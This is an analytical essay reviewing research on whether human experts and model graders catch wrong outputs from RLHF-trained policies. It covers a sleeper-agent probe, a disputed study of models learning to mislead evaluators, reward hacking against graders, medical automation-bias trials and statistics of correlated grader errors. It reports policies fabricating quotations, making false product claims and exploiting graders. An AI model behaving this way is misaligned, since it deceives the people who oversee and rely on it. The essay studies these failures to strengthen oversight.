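If people cannot see that an output is wrong, the model's internal state might still reveal the error. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text). The method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt.

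To build the probe, researchers feed the model two short texts in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and researchers measure how far the activations for a new output lie along it. On the sleeper agent, the probe had a 99.3% probability of ranking a randomly chosen bad output above a randomly chosen good one, compared with 50% for guessing.

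The probe did no better than chance on the RLHF-trained policy, even though the researchers had added a small neural network, searched over its settings and reported the best result. They conclude that a detector's success on deliberately planted deception is a poor predictor of whether it will catch errors that arise during training.

One possible explanation is that the sleeper agent switches between two modes of behaviour, which shows clearly in its activations, while the RLHF policy writes what earned reward. If a policy does not represent which outputs are wrong, a probe has nothing to detect. But the experiment used only one family of probes on small models, so it cannot rule out a useful signal in the activations.

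### The re-analysis

The main challenge came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, presented at ICLR 2026. They had meant to extend the work to AI feedback, and began by rerunning the reading experiment with the general reward and the original code. At first they reproduced the result, with the reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original fine-tuned model chose B on 88.5% of questions before any reinforcement learning.

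Chandna and colleagues traced this to two faults in the code. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average story's length. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86–88% of them as lacking enough information to determine the answer. Given the full stories, GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly. A policy that answered correctly whenever it had enough information, and guessed otherwise, would be right only about 57% of the time.

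The second fault was that the reward models received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story. They could not be used to check whether a quotation was real or the chosen answer was right, so they could only reward how an argument read. The policy usually could not find the right answer either, so it could learn little except how to defend a guess convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither fault. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, so a reader would probably assume the omission was shorthand.

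They then changed the experiment in three ways. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Since Llama 2 accepts at most 4,096 tokens, less than the average story, they replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. They also rewrote the prompts, so that the policy reasoned before answering and the reward model looked for evidence in the story. With these changes, accuracy rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72%. (An appendix describes the rise as 36% to 70%. A start below 50% presumably reflects incomplete responses, which the new format made common early in training.)

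To find out how much of this was due to the story, they ran a third version with the new model and prompts but the old faults.

| Version | Story available | Model and prompts | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 2, original prompts | About 52% to 50% |
| Corrected | Complete for both | Llama 3.1, new prompts | 49% to 72% |
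| Old faults restored | Cut for the policy, absent for the reward model | Llama 3.1, new prompts | Little better than guessing |

The second and third versions differ in access to the story, so it seems clear that the policy needed the story to learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues argue that a policy that could get so much more reward by answering correctly was unlikely to learn to mislead. This fits the finding by Lyu and colleagues that exploitation developed on problems the policy rarely solved, but not on those it usually solved.

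The third version does not support everything they infer from it, though. Their summary attributes the original pattern, in which the reward rises and accuracy falls, entirely to the two faults. But the pattern was also absent from the third version, which had both faults, so the change of model or the new prompts must have contributed. They did not test these separately.

The new prompts could matter a good deal. They told both models that a checker would compare every quotation with the story, and told the reward model not to trust quotations that failed the check. This removes much of the reward for fabricating quotations, which was one of the main ways the original policy had misled people.

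The worry also does not depend on accuracy falling. If the reward rises while accuracy stays close to guessing, the policy may be learning to write more convincing arguments without becoming more accurate. The original decline, from about 52% to 50%, was itself slight. Chandna and colleagues ran no human study, which would be needed to show whether people would have found the third version's wrong answers more convincing.

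The same gap affects the corrected version, where the trained policy still answered 28% of questions wrongly. The policy improved overall, but a developer who re-grades its outputs also needs to know how often people would accept those wrong answers. The false positive rate could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The re-analysis covers only the general reading reward, not the task-specific one. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team had a limited academic budget. They point out that the task-specific reward model was never given the stories either, even when it was trained on human verdicts. I see no reason to think that setting was sounder.

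The objections to the programming result are weaker. The code limited both prompts and the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The prompt limit cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues suggest that the program limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to follow. They call the truncation less extreme than in the reading task and did not expect it to account for most of the effect. They also found no fault in the programming reward comparable to the missing story. That reward was computed by running each program on real tests, although only two.

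### The original team's reply

The original researchers stand by their interpretation. They say they intended the flaws in the reward, because the experiment was meant to show what happens when supervision is flawed. They say they did not intend the effect on people, because they had not prompted the policy to deceive, fine-tuned it on deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They argue that a reward that a policy can exploit does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since rewards learned from human preferences are exploitable too.

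They defend the truncation by replying that popular reinforcement-learning software commonly shortens inputs. They accept that leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts, but say that many other companies may not. They defend the missing story by replying that people with limited time cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article simulates realistic supervision. They cite earlier experiments on debate in which the judges could not read the whole text.

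Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in those experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations. This seems right, and it weakens the comparison. A person with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation, while a reward model without the passage cannot check anything. The defence of truncation is even weaker. A developer who noticed that a policy always answered with the same letter would look for a bug before training further, even though shortened inputs may well be common.

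One part of the human result is more striking because the reward models did not see the story. The evaluators did, yet arguments optimized to satisfy the reward models also persuaded them. Having more information than the automatic grader was not enough to protect the evaluators, at least within three minutes.

### What survives

The re-analysis does not challenge the human verdicts themselves. In all three settings, human evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often after the model was trained. They were paid to judge correctly and did not know which policy they were judging. This is evidence that optimizing outputs against an automatic reward can raise people's false positive rate.

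It is unclear whether ordinary training produces such outputs, and how often. For the reading task, the answer depends on a reward that could not detect errors and a policy that usually lacked the information to avoid them. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute the general risk, and they note that systems trained on feedback from their users have misled people in practice. But they think the faults probably inflated the reported effects considerably, which is a reasonable conclusion for the reading task.

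The programming result is the better guide to expert re-grading because the evaluators could check the outputs, the reward measured something real, and training on all the tests misled people far less. But it comes from ten students and one small model, and the reward was unusually weak for the task, since the dataset had many more tests the researchers could have used. A developer whose rubric grader checks only a few easily met criteria may be in a similar position, though one whose grader has a reliable reference answer probably isn't.

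### Later evidence

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment with human subjects, using either the original or the corrected set-up. Several later studies address parts of the question.

The closest experiment is in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and university courses. Only the chatbot could see a table of each option's features. When the reward was based on the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell. In the shopping task, the benefit fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did.

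In those training runs, however, a language model played the customer. Liang and colleagues did run an online study with people, and found that a chatbot trained on feedback given after simulated outcomes left participants better off and more satisfied. That study is evidence about how advice affects customers, but it does not measure how often a grader looking for errors accepts a wrong output.

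*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares language-model graders with human annotators on 200 answers to factual questions, half from before reinforcement learning and half from after. No grader accepted an answer that the annotators had rejected, which the paper presents as confirmation that the policy's gains were not due to reward hacking. But the comparison assumes the annotators were correct, so it would miss any errors they shared with the graders. Such errors may have been rare, since short factual answers probably leave little room for persuasion.

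*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that graders can be misled even when no inputs are missing. The researchers trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the grader. The grader saw the whole problem and the policy's visible solution. The reward still rose while accuracy on new problems fell from its peak, and the grader's verdicts became less closely related to correctness. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this if the researchers limited the length of its criticisms. Without a limit, the critic learned to win by writing at length, whether or not the solution was wrong.

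Kenton and colleagues therefore observed the step that the re-analysis questioned, in a much more capable model. Training against a grader with access to the full problem produced wrong solutions that the grader accepted. But the grader was a language model, and nobody has tested whether those solutions would also have convinced a mathematician.

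## How far expertise protects a grader

Developers who re-grade outputs usually want better-qualified people than the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and may expect them to be harder to mislead. How reasonable that expectation is depends on what the qualifications consist of. Expertise covers at least three things, and a person can have one without the others:

- Field knowledge means knowing the subject well enough to work out the right answer unaided.
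- Error-finding skill means being good at spotting mistakes in other people's work, as examiners, editors and code reviewers have to be.
- Familiarity with model failures means knowing how language models tend to go wrong, for example by inventing references that look real.

Knowledge of a subject and practice at checking reasoning don't always go together. A cardiologist may know the right treatment but rarely check anyone else's reasoning, while an editor who doesn't know the treatment can still catch a contradiction in a cardiology paper.

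Wen and colleagues' readers needed little field knowledge, because the evidence was in the passage. The teachers and editors among them presumably had practice at finding errors. The programmers knew Python but were students rather than specialists in algorithms. The researchers recruited neither group for familiarity with model failures. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how much deep field knowledge would have helped. Most of the evidence on that comes from medicine, where researchers have given physicians wrong output from real or simulated AI systems and measured how often it misled them.

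### Experience in reading medical images

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

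| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups were within three percentage points of one another. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a developer who tested graders mainly on correct outputs would see little reason to pay for senior ones. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time.

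These percentages compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so part of the fall may be the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline.

A smaller experiment from 2025 is more encouraging. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI annotations and once without. Some annotations marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

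The nine readers were split into three groups, so each of these figures probably rests on three people. The false alarms may also have been familiar to specialists. One was an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery branches off, and another was an artery that divides and rejoins. If the very experienced readers resisted the false alarms because they had often seen these lookalikes, their experience might not protect them against an error they had never seen. Reinforcement learning can produce such unfamiliar errors, which need not resemble human mistakes.

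Wrong output can also mislead experts by leaving something out. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancers. The readers knew how to recognise a cancer, but without a prompt they looked at the cancers less often and for a shorter time. A physician grading a chatbot's reply could similarly fail to notice that a warning is missing.

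### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for its suggestions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the original recommendations, and the other got a version with errors deliberately inserted into three of the six.

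Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning against a rubric without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original advice and 73.3% with the faulty advice, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the faulty advice.

The effect was probably larger on the three cases with faulty advice. If the averages cover all six cases and the whole loss came from those three, the reasoning score on them fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the scores of those who read the faulty advice may have fallen further.

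All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate model output critically. The course did not fully protect them, though it may have helped; the trial had no untrained group for comparison. Knowing in general how models fail seems to offer limited protection when the reader doesn't know which outputs contain failures.

Pointing out the doubtful cases appears to work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some of the physicians also saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, averaged from the judgments of three language models from different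 families. This group reasoned significantly better than the physicians who saw only the recommendations.

The cues supplied no medical facts, so the physicians presumably had enough medical knowledge to do better but had not always used it. They received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the cues' effects. A developer could add similar warnings to expert re-grading, but a traffic light computed by language models will stay green for any error those models miss.

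### Whether explanations help experts find errors

An explanation gives an expert more to check, but it may also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared these effects in 101 American radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

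Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group. The gain was 5.0 points for those who saw only a diagnosis and 2.5 points for those who saw a ranked list, both too small to distinguish from chance.

The format of GPT-4's output mattered even more when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time after reading step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% of the time after a bare diagnosis. After a ranked list, they repeated the wrong first item between 63% and 80% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning therefore doesn't seem to have made errors more persuasive than a bare diagnosis did, which counts against the simplest version of the worry that fluent explanations mislead experts.

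The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the three groups didn't see the same errors. Some radiologists would also have reached the same wrong diagnosis unaided. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage, but this also removed many cases in which the advice could have made a difference.

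Experts can also fail to benefit from correct output. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked it poor questions or failed to recognise correct answers. A grader who failed to recognise correct answers would have a low true positive rate.

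According to Sánchez, the evidence that relying on AI can impair performance comes from single studies or limited designs, so it is too weak to establish how large or lasting the effect is. The same caution seems fair for the percentages above. They show that qualified people can be misled, but a developer shouldn't use any of them to estimate a particular expert's false positive rate.

### From taking advice to grading

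A physician has to produce a diagnosis, and deferring to a system that is usually right can be a sensible way to do it. In the mammography experiment, a radiologist who copied all 40 suggestions after the training set would have been right on 28 of them, or 70%. If the averages in the table apply to those 40 images, the very experienced readers were right on about 71% and the inexperienced ones on about 62%. Copying would therefore have lowered the first group's accuracy by about one percentage point and raised the second group's by about eight. A grader who accepted every output, by contrast, would have a false positive rate of 100%, and the verdicts would not help anyone tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

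The medical figures could therefore be too pessimistic for expert re-grading, where the expert's job is to find the wrong outputs. But they could also be too optimistic, because the radiologists had the scan and could form their own view of it, while a grader may have only the question and the response.

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* survey that comes closer to grading. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four abstracts written by GPT-5 Thinking. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

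If intending to act counts as acceptance, the true positive rate was 78% and the false positive rate was about 58%, a ratio of 1.35. An acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an output is right by 1.35. When half the outputs are wrong, this raises the probability that an accepted output is right from 50% to only 57%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so the data are compatible with the physicians being unable to tell the two kinds of abstract apart.

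The physicians' ratings were no better at separating true abstracts from false ones. They rated the true abstracts 3.15 for accuracy on average and the false ones 2.88, a difference that could easily be chance, and they scored the two almost identically for structure. They gave higher marks for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. This correlation doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that persuasiveness alone drove the decisions, because a physician who believes a claim for any reason will probably rate it as accurate and be willing to act on it.

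Intending to act is also an imperfect stand-in for a grader's verdict, since a careful physician may believe an abstract without changing a treatment because of it. Knowledge of the field was of little help with these abstracts, because a physician can reject an invented result from memory only if it conflicts with something they already know. That may explain why these physicians did so much worse than the experienced readers of brain scans, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

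None of these medical studies compared outputs from before and after training against a grader. Researchers usually chose the errors themselves or kept the ones a finished model made. Inserted errors were not selected by a reward, so the rate at which experts miss them is closer to a false positive rate at an early checkpoint than at a late one. However, errors deliberately written to be plausible may be harder to catch than those from a typical early checkpoint.

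### Knowledgeable readers and RL-trained reasoning

A small study, *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), showed outputs from before and after reinforcement learning to people who knew something about the subject. It trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict how people choose between gambles. One problem offered either $27 for certain or a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. The model reasoned about how people would choose and then predicted what share would pick each option. Apart from a small bonus for the correct format, the reward was one minus the difference between the predicted share and the real one, so it did not depend on how good the reasoning sounded.

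The researchers then recruited 20 people, mostly graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty, half of them from psychology or cognitive science. Participants rated their own knowledge of risky decision-making at 3.5 out of 5 on average. In each of ten trials, a participant read reasoning from the original model and from the trained one, in random order and without the final predictions, and picked the more reasonable. Participants chose the trained model's reasoning in 61.5% of trials. Because there were so few participants, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 51% to 72%.

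The experiment did not measure whether people really choose for the reasons given in either explanation, so the preference could reflect better reasoning, more appealing reasoning or both. There is some evidence that the reasoning improved, at least for prediction. When Zhu and colleagues gave the trained model's reasoning to the original model, the original model's squared prediction error fell from 0.069 to 0.021. But reasoning can lead to a good prediction without describing how people decide.

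Reinforcement learning can make reasoning more attractive to fairly knowledgeable readers even when the reward ignores their opinion. Their preference is not evidence that the training misled them. Like these researchers, a developer who asked experts only which of two checkpoints reasoned better would learn their preference but could not tell what caused it.

### Whether a more capable judge resists better

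Graders with more expertise might be harder to mislead. No one seems to have tested this on people during a training run, but Wang tested it on language models. A judge's reliability might depend only on how much more capable it is than the policy, or it might depend on the judge's own ability, whichever policy it faces. To separate these explanations, Wang trained two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of several sizes from several model families, which gave 12 combinations.

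Wang measured a judge's initial ability as the probability that it would score a randomly chosen right solution above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The results for the smaller policy were:

| Judge | Initial ability | False positive rate before training | False positive rate, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% |
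| Llama, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |

Judges that were better at telling right from wrong at the start generally ended up less badly fooled. To compare judges with different starting points, Wang calculated how far each false positive rate had moved from its initial value towards 100%:

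fooled fraction = (later rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between initial ability and the eventual fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the capability gap and the fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Two comparisons also count against the gap explanation. In one, the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead over the smaller policy than the seven-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If the gap were decisive, the smaller judge should have lasted at least as long, but it reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 after about 17 steps, while the larger judge took about 45. Wang acknowledges, however, that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

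A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of how often it was fooled. The larger judge in each family was fooled less, but the three judges with seven or eight billion parameters ended with false positive rates of 47%, 76% and 89%. If experts are similar, a developer would learn more from measuring how well candidates tell right outputs from wrong ones than from their job titles or years of practice. Even a good score on that measure would not guarantee much protection, because the seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge was the best in the table at the start and its false positive rate still roughly tripled.

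The comparison with experts has limits. Wang's judges are language models that answered yes or no immediately, without written reasoning, whereas a mathematician could solve each problem independently. The judges also supplied the reward, so the policies trained directly against them. An expert who only re-grades the outputs is not a direct target. Wang also cites work in which policies exploited more accurate graders of mathematics, especially those that researchers had fine-tuned for the task. More able judges may therefore have an advantage only when they are general-purpose models without such tuning.

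### What expertise buys, and the missing experiment

Field knowledge seems to reduce the false positive rate when experts can examine something besides the response and the error is of a kind they would recognise. It helps less when they have only a plausible text. Familiarity with model failures is useful if experts know where to look as a result, but a general warning that models make mistakes isn't enough. The evidence on error-finding skill is the thinnest, because the medical studies selected people for their qualifications and not for their record of catching mistakes.

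These conclusions come from outputs that nobody had optimized against a grader. Apparently no one has tested the conclusions during reinforcement learning by having domain experts grade outputs from several checkpoints of one training run, on problems with known answers. Researchers would train a policy against a rubric grader and give the experts outputs from early and late checkpoints, without showing them the answers or telling them which checkpoint produced each output. The main comparison would use problems that the policy got wrong both early and late in training, as in Wen and colleagues' analysis. A set of correct outputs would show whether the experts had also become worse at recognizing correct work.

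Researchers could separate the effects of field knowledge, error-finding skill, and familiarity with the model's errors by recruiting specialists and non-specialists, first testing how well each person finds errors in human work, and showing half of each group examples of errors from an earlier run. If the specialists' false positive rate rose as much as the non-specialists', field knowledge would have lowered the initial rate without slowing its increase.

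The basic version would take only about 90 hours of expert time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 35%, the researchers would need about 135 wrong outputs from each of two checkpoints, if each output received one verdict and the verdicts were independent. At ten minutes per output, grading the wrong outputs would take about 45 hours, and grading an equal number of right ones would take another 45.

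## When agreement with experts stops being evidence of correctness

An experiment of that kind needs problems with known answers. Developers who re-grade outputs in fields like medicine rarely have them, so they rely on agreement, either between the rubric grader and an expert or among several experts. Both kinds of agreement can rise during training while the outputs get no better.

### How agreement can rise while the expert gets worse

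Suppose an expert re-grades 100 outputs from an early checkpoint and 100 from a late one. In each batch, 50 outputs are correct, and the grader and the expert accept all of them. In the early batch, the grader accepts 15 of the 50 wrong outputs, and the expert accepts 5 of those. In the late batch, the grader accepts 45 of the 50 wrong outputs, and the expert accepts 40 of those. The expert rejects everything the grader rejects.

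| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right, both accept | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong, both accept | 5 | 40 |
| Wrong, only the grader accepts | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong, both reject | 35 | 5 |
| Agreement between grader and expert | 90% | 95% |
| Grader's false positive rate | 30% | 90% |
| Expert's false positive rate | 10% | 80% |

The grader and the expert agree on 90 early outputs (50 right ones that both accept, 5 wrong ones that both accept, and 35 wrong ones that both reject) and 95 late ones (50, 40, and 5, respectively). Agreement counts a wrong output that both accept the same as a right one. Both accept 35 more wrong outputs at the late checkpoint and reject 30 fewer, so agreement rises by five points while the expert's false positive rate rises from 10% to 80%.

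Disagreements between the grader and the expert reveal only the errors they don't share. A developer who investigated every disagreement would find 10 of the grader's 15 errors in the early batch, but only 5 of its 45 in the late one. The number of disagreements has halved, which looks like progress. If the developer takes the expert's verdicts as correct, the late policy appears to be right 90% of the time when it is actually right 50% of the time, and the grader appears to accept half of the wrong outputs when it actually accepts nine tenths.

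Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, falls from 0.79 to 0.64 in this example, but the drop doesn't show that the expert made mistakes. A much better policy could have produced exactly the same verdicts. Suppose 90 of the late outputs were right and both the expert and the grader accepted them, while the expert rejected all ten wrong outputs and the grader accepted five of those. Both would again accept 90 outputs, the grader alone would accept 5, and both would reject 5. Kappa would again be 0.64, even though the expert made no mistakes. No statistic calculated from these verdicts alone can distinguish the two cases.

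The numbers are invented, and the rise in the false positive rate is much larger than the 18 to 24 points that Wen and colleagues measured in people. A smaller rise would affect agreement in the same way as long as the graders shared most of the new errors.

### Why more experts may not help

Adding experts helps catch wrong outputs only to the extent that the experts make different mistakes. If three experts each accept 10% of wrong outputs and their errors are independent, a majority will accept only 2.8% of them, and all three will agree in accepting only 0.1%. But if the 10% are the outputs that cite an invented clinical trial, and none of the experts has time to look trials up, all three will accept the same outputs, and the majority's false positive rate will still be 10%. Keeping the experts from seeing one another's verdicts prevents copying, but it doesn't remove a shared cause of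 error like this one.

Majority voting can also increase the error rate once individual experts accept more than half of the wrong outputs. If each expert accepts 80% of them, as at the late checkpoint, and their errors are independent, a majority of three would accept about 90%.

Agreement among the experts is also weak evidence that they are right. Two experts who err independently and each accept 10% of wrong outputs will agree on 82% of those outputs, mostly because both reject them. They will agree just as often if each accepts 90%, because both will then accept most of the wrong outputs.

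The best measurements of shared errors come from language models standing in for people. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli converted the average correlation between two models' errors into a number of effective votes:

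effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

The correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

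Better judges may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that chose the better of two responses with 91–93% accuracy. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of five weaker open models had a correlation of only 0.20. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, but the pattern fits tentative evidence from Wang's experiment that errors which fool stronger graders transfer more easily. If the pattern holds for people, a panel of senior specialists could be less independent than a mixed one, though nobody seems to have tested this on outputs from a training run.

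Human judges seem more independent than models. Kohli estimates that ten annotators provided between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. This probably overstates their independence, because the majority's answer was defined as correct, so a mistake that most annotators shared would have counted as correct. The annotators were also not experts, and were not judging text that a policy had learned to make acceptable.

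A developer who overlooks errors that experts share will become too confident in the outputs they accept. Suppose each expert accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones, and half of the outputs are correct. One acceptance raises the probability that an output is correct to 75%. Three acceptances, treated as independent, raise it to 96%. If a common cause makes all three experts give the same verdict, the probability should stay at 75%.

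Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove the general result that when judges share a persistent bias, a method that treats their judgments as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that further inspections are useless when a judge would be equally likely to approve a correct label and a wrong one that the bias favours. In some of these cases it helps to ask for a new label instead of another opinion on the existing one. For example, a physician who works out the dose from the patient's details may not repeat the mistake of three colleagues who read the proposed dose and found it plausible.

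### Estimating error rates without known answers

Statisticians can estimate graders' error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Medical researchers use the same methods to evaluate diagnostic tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. The methods treat each case's true status as a hidden, or latent, class and estimate the error rates that best explain the pattern of verdicts. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* traces the idea back at least to Dawid and Skene in 1979.

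Their procedure can start from the majority verdict on each output. It uses these provisional verdicts to estimate how often each grader errs, then recalculates the probability that each output is right, giving more weight to more reliable graders. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because enough graders provide as many independent facts as there are unknowns. Two graders judging one batch of outputs leave five unknowns: the policy's accuracy and each grader's true and false positive rates. Each output gets one of four patterns of verdicts, but the shares of the four patterns add up to 100%, so they provide only three independent facts. A third grader raises both counts to seven.

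Hui and Walter's method needs only two graders because it uses two groups of cases, which provide six known quantities to solve for six unknowns. It also needs three assumptions, which *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists for blood tests. The disease must be more common in one group than in the other, each test must have the same error rates in both groups, and the two tests must err independently among animals with the same true disease status. The method can do well when these assumptions roughly hold. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied it to machine classifiers of breast tumours without using the true diagnoses. For one classifier, the two estimated error rates were 0.101 and 0.453, and the true rates were 0.132 and 0.451.

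For the two groups, two sets of prompts answered by the same checkpoint would be a better choice than an early and a late checkpoint. Using two checkpoints would assume that the experts' error rates stayed the same during training, which is what the developer wants to find out. With two sets of prompts, however, experts may also err more often on the harder set.

Under the independence assumption, graders can agree because an output is right or because it is wrong, but among wrong outputs, one grader's acceptance doesn't make another's more likely. Shared errors violate this assumption. If graders accept the same wrong outputs for a common reason, the method counts their agreement as evidence that those outputs are right.

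The late batch in the worked example shows how badly this can go. Add a second expert who gives the same verdicts as the first, so that there are three graders. All three accept 90 outputs, the rubric grader alone accepts 5, and all three reject 5. A latent-class model can explain this pattern perfectly:

| | Latent-class estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are right | 90% | 50% |
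| Rubric grader's false positive rate | 50% | 90% |
| Each expert's false positive rate | 0% | 80% |

Because the model fits the verdicts perfectly, a test of its fit would not reveal a problem. The estimates are also the same as those a developer would get by assuming the experts are always right.

Less extreme dependence between tests does less damage, but it can still make a test look worse than it is. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated 500 patients and five imperfect tests, four of which were similar and one of which worked differently. In one scenario, the four similar tests tended to miss the same infected patients, but the researchers analysed the data as if all five tests were independent. The analysis underestimated how often the fifth test correctly cleared healthy patients,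 and its 95% interval for that rate contained the true value in only 8.3% of simulations. Presumably the analysis classed some infected patients as healthy because the four similar tests had missed them, then counted the fifth test's correct detections as false alarms. In expert re-grading, the same problem could make the one physician who notices an invented trial look unreliable.

Even so, Keddie and colleagues found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than wrongly assuming that one test was perfect. A latent-class estimate may therefore improve on treating an expert as the gold signal, if the experts share only some of their errors.

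Some latent-class models allow for dependence, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that the analyst must then know which tests are dependent. For blood tests, biology may show this, because tests that measure the same substance will probably fail together. A developer would have to know which experts share a blind spot, and training may have created that blind spot recently. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the independence assumption because language models share training data and alignment methods. The verdicts then determine only a range of possible values instead of a single estimate.

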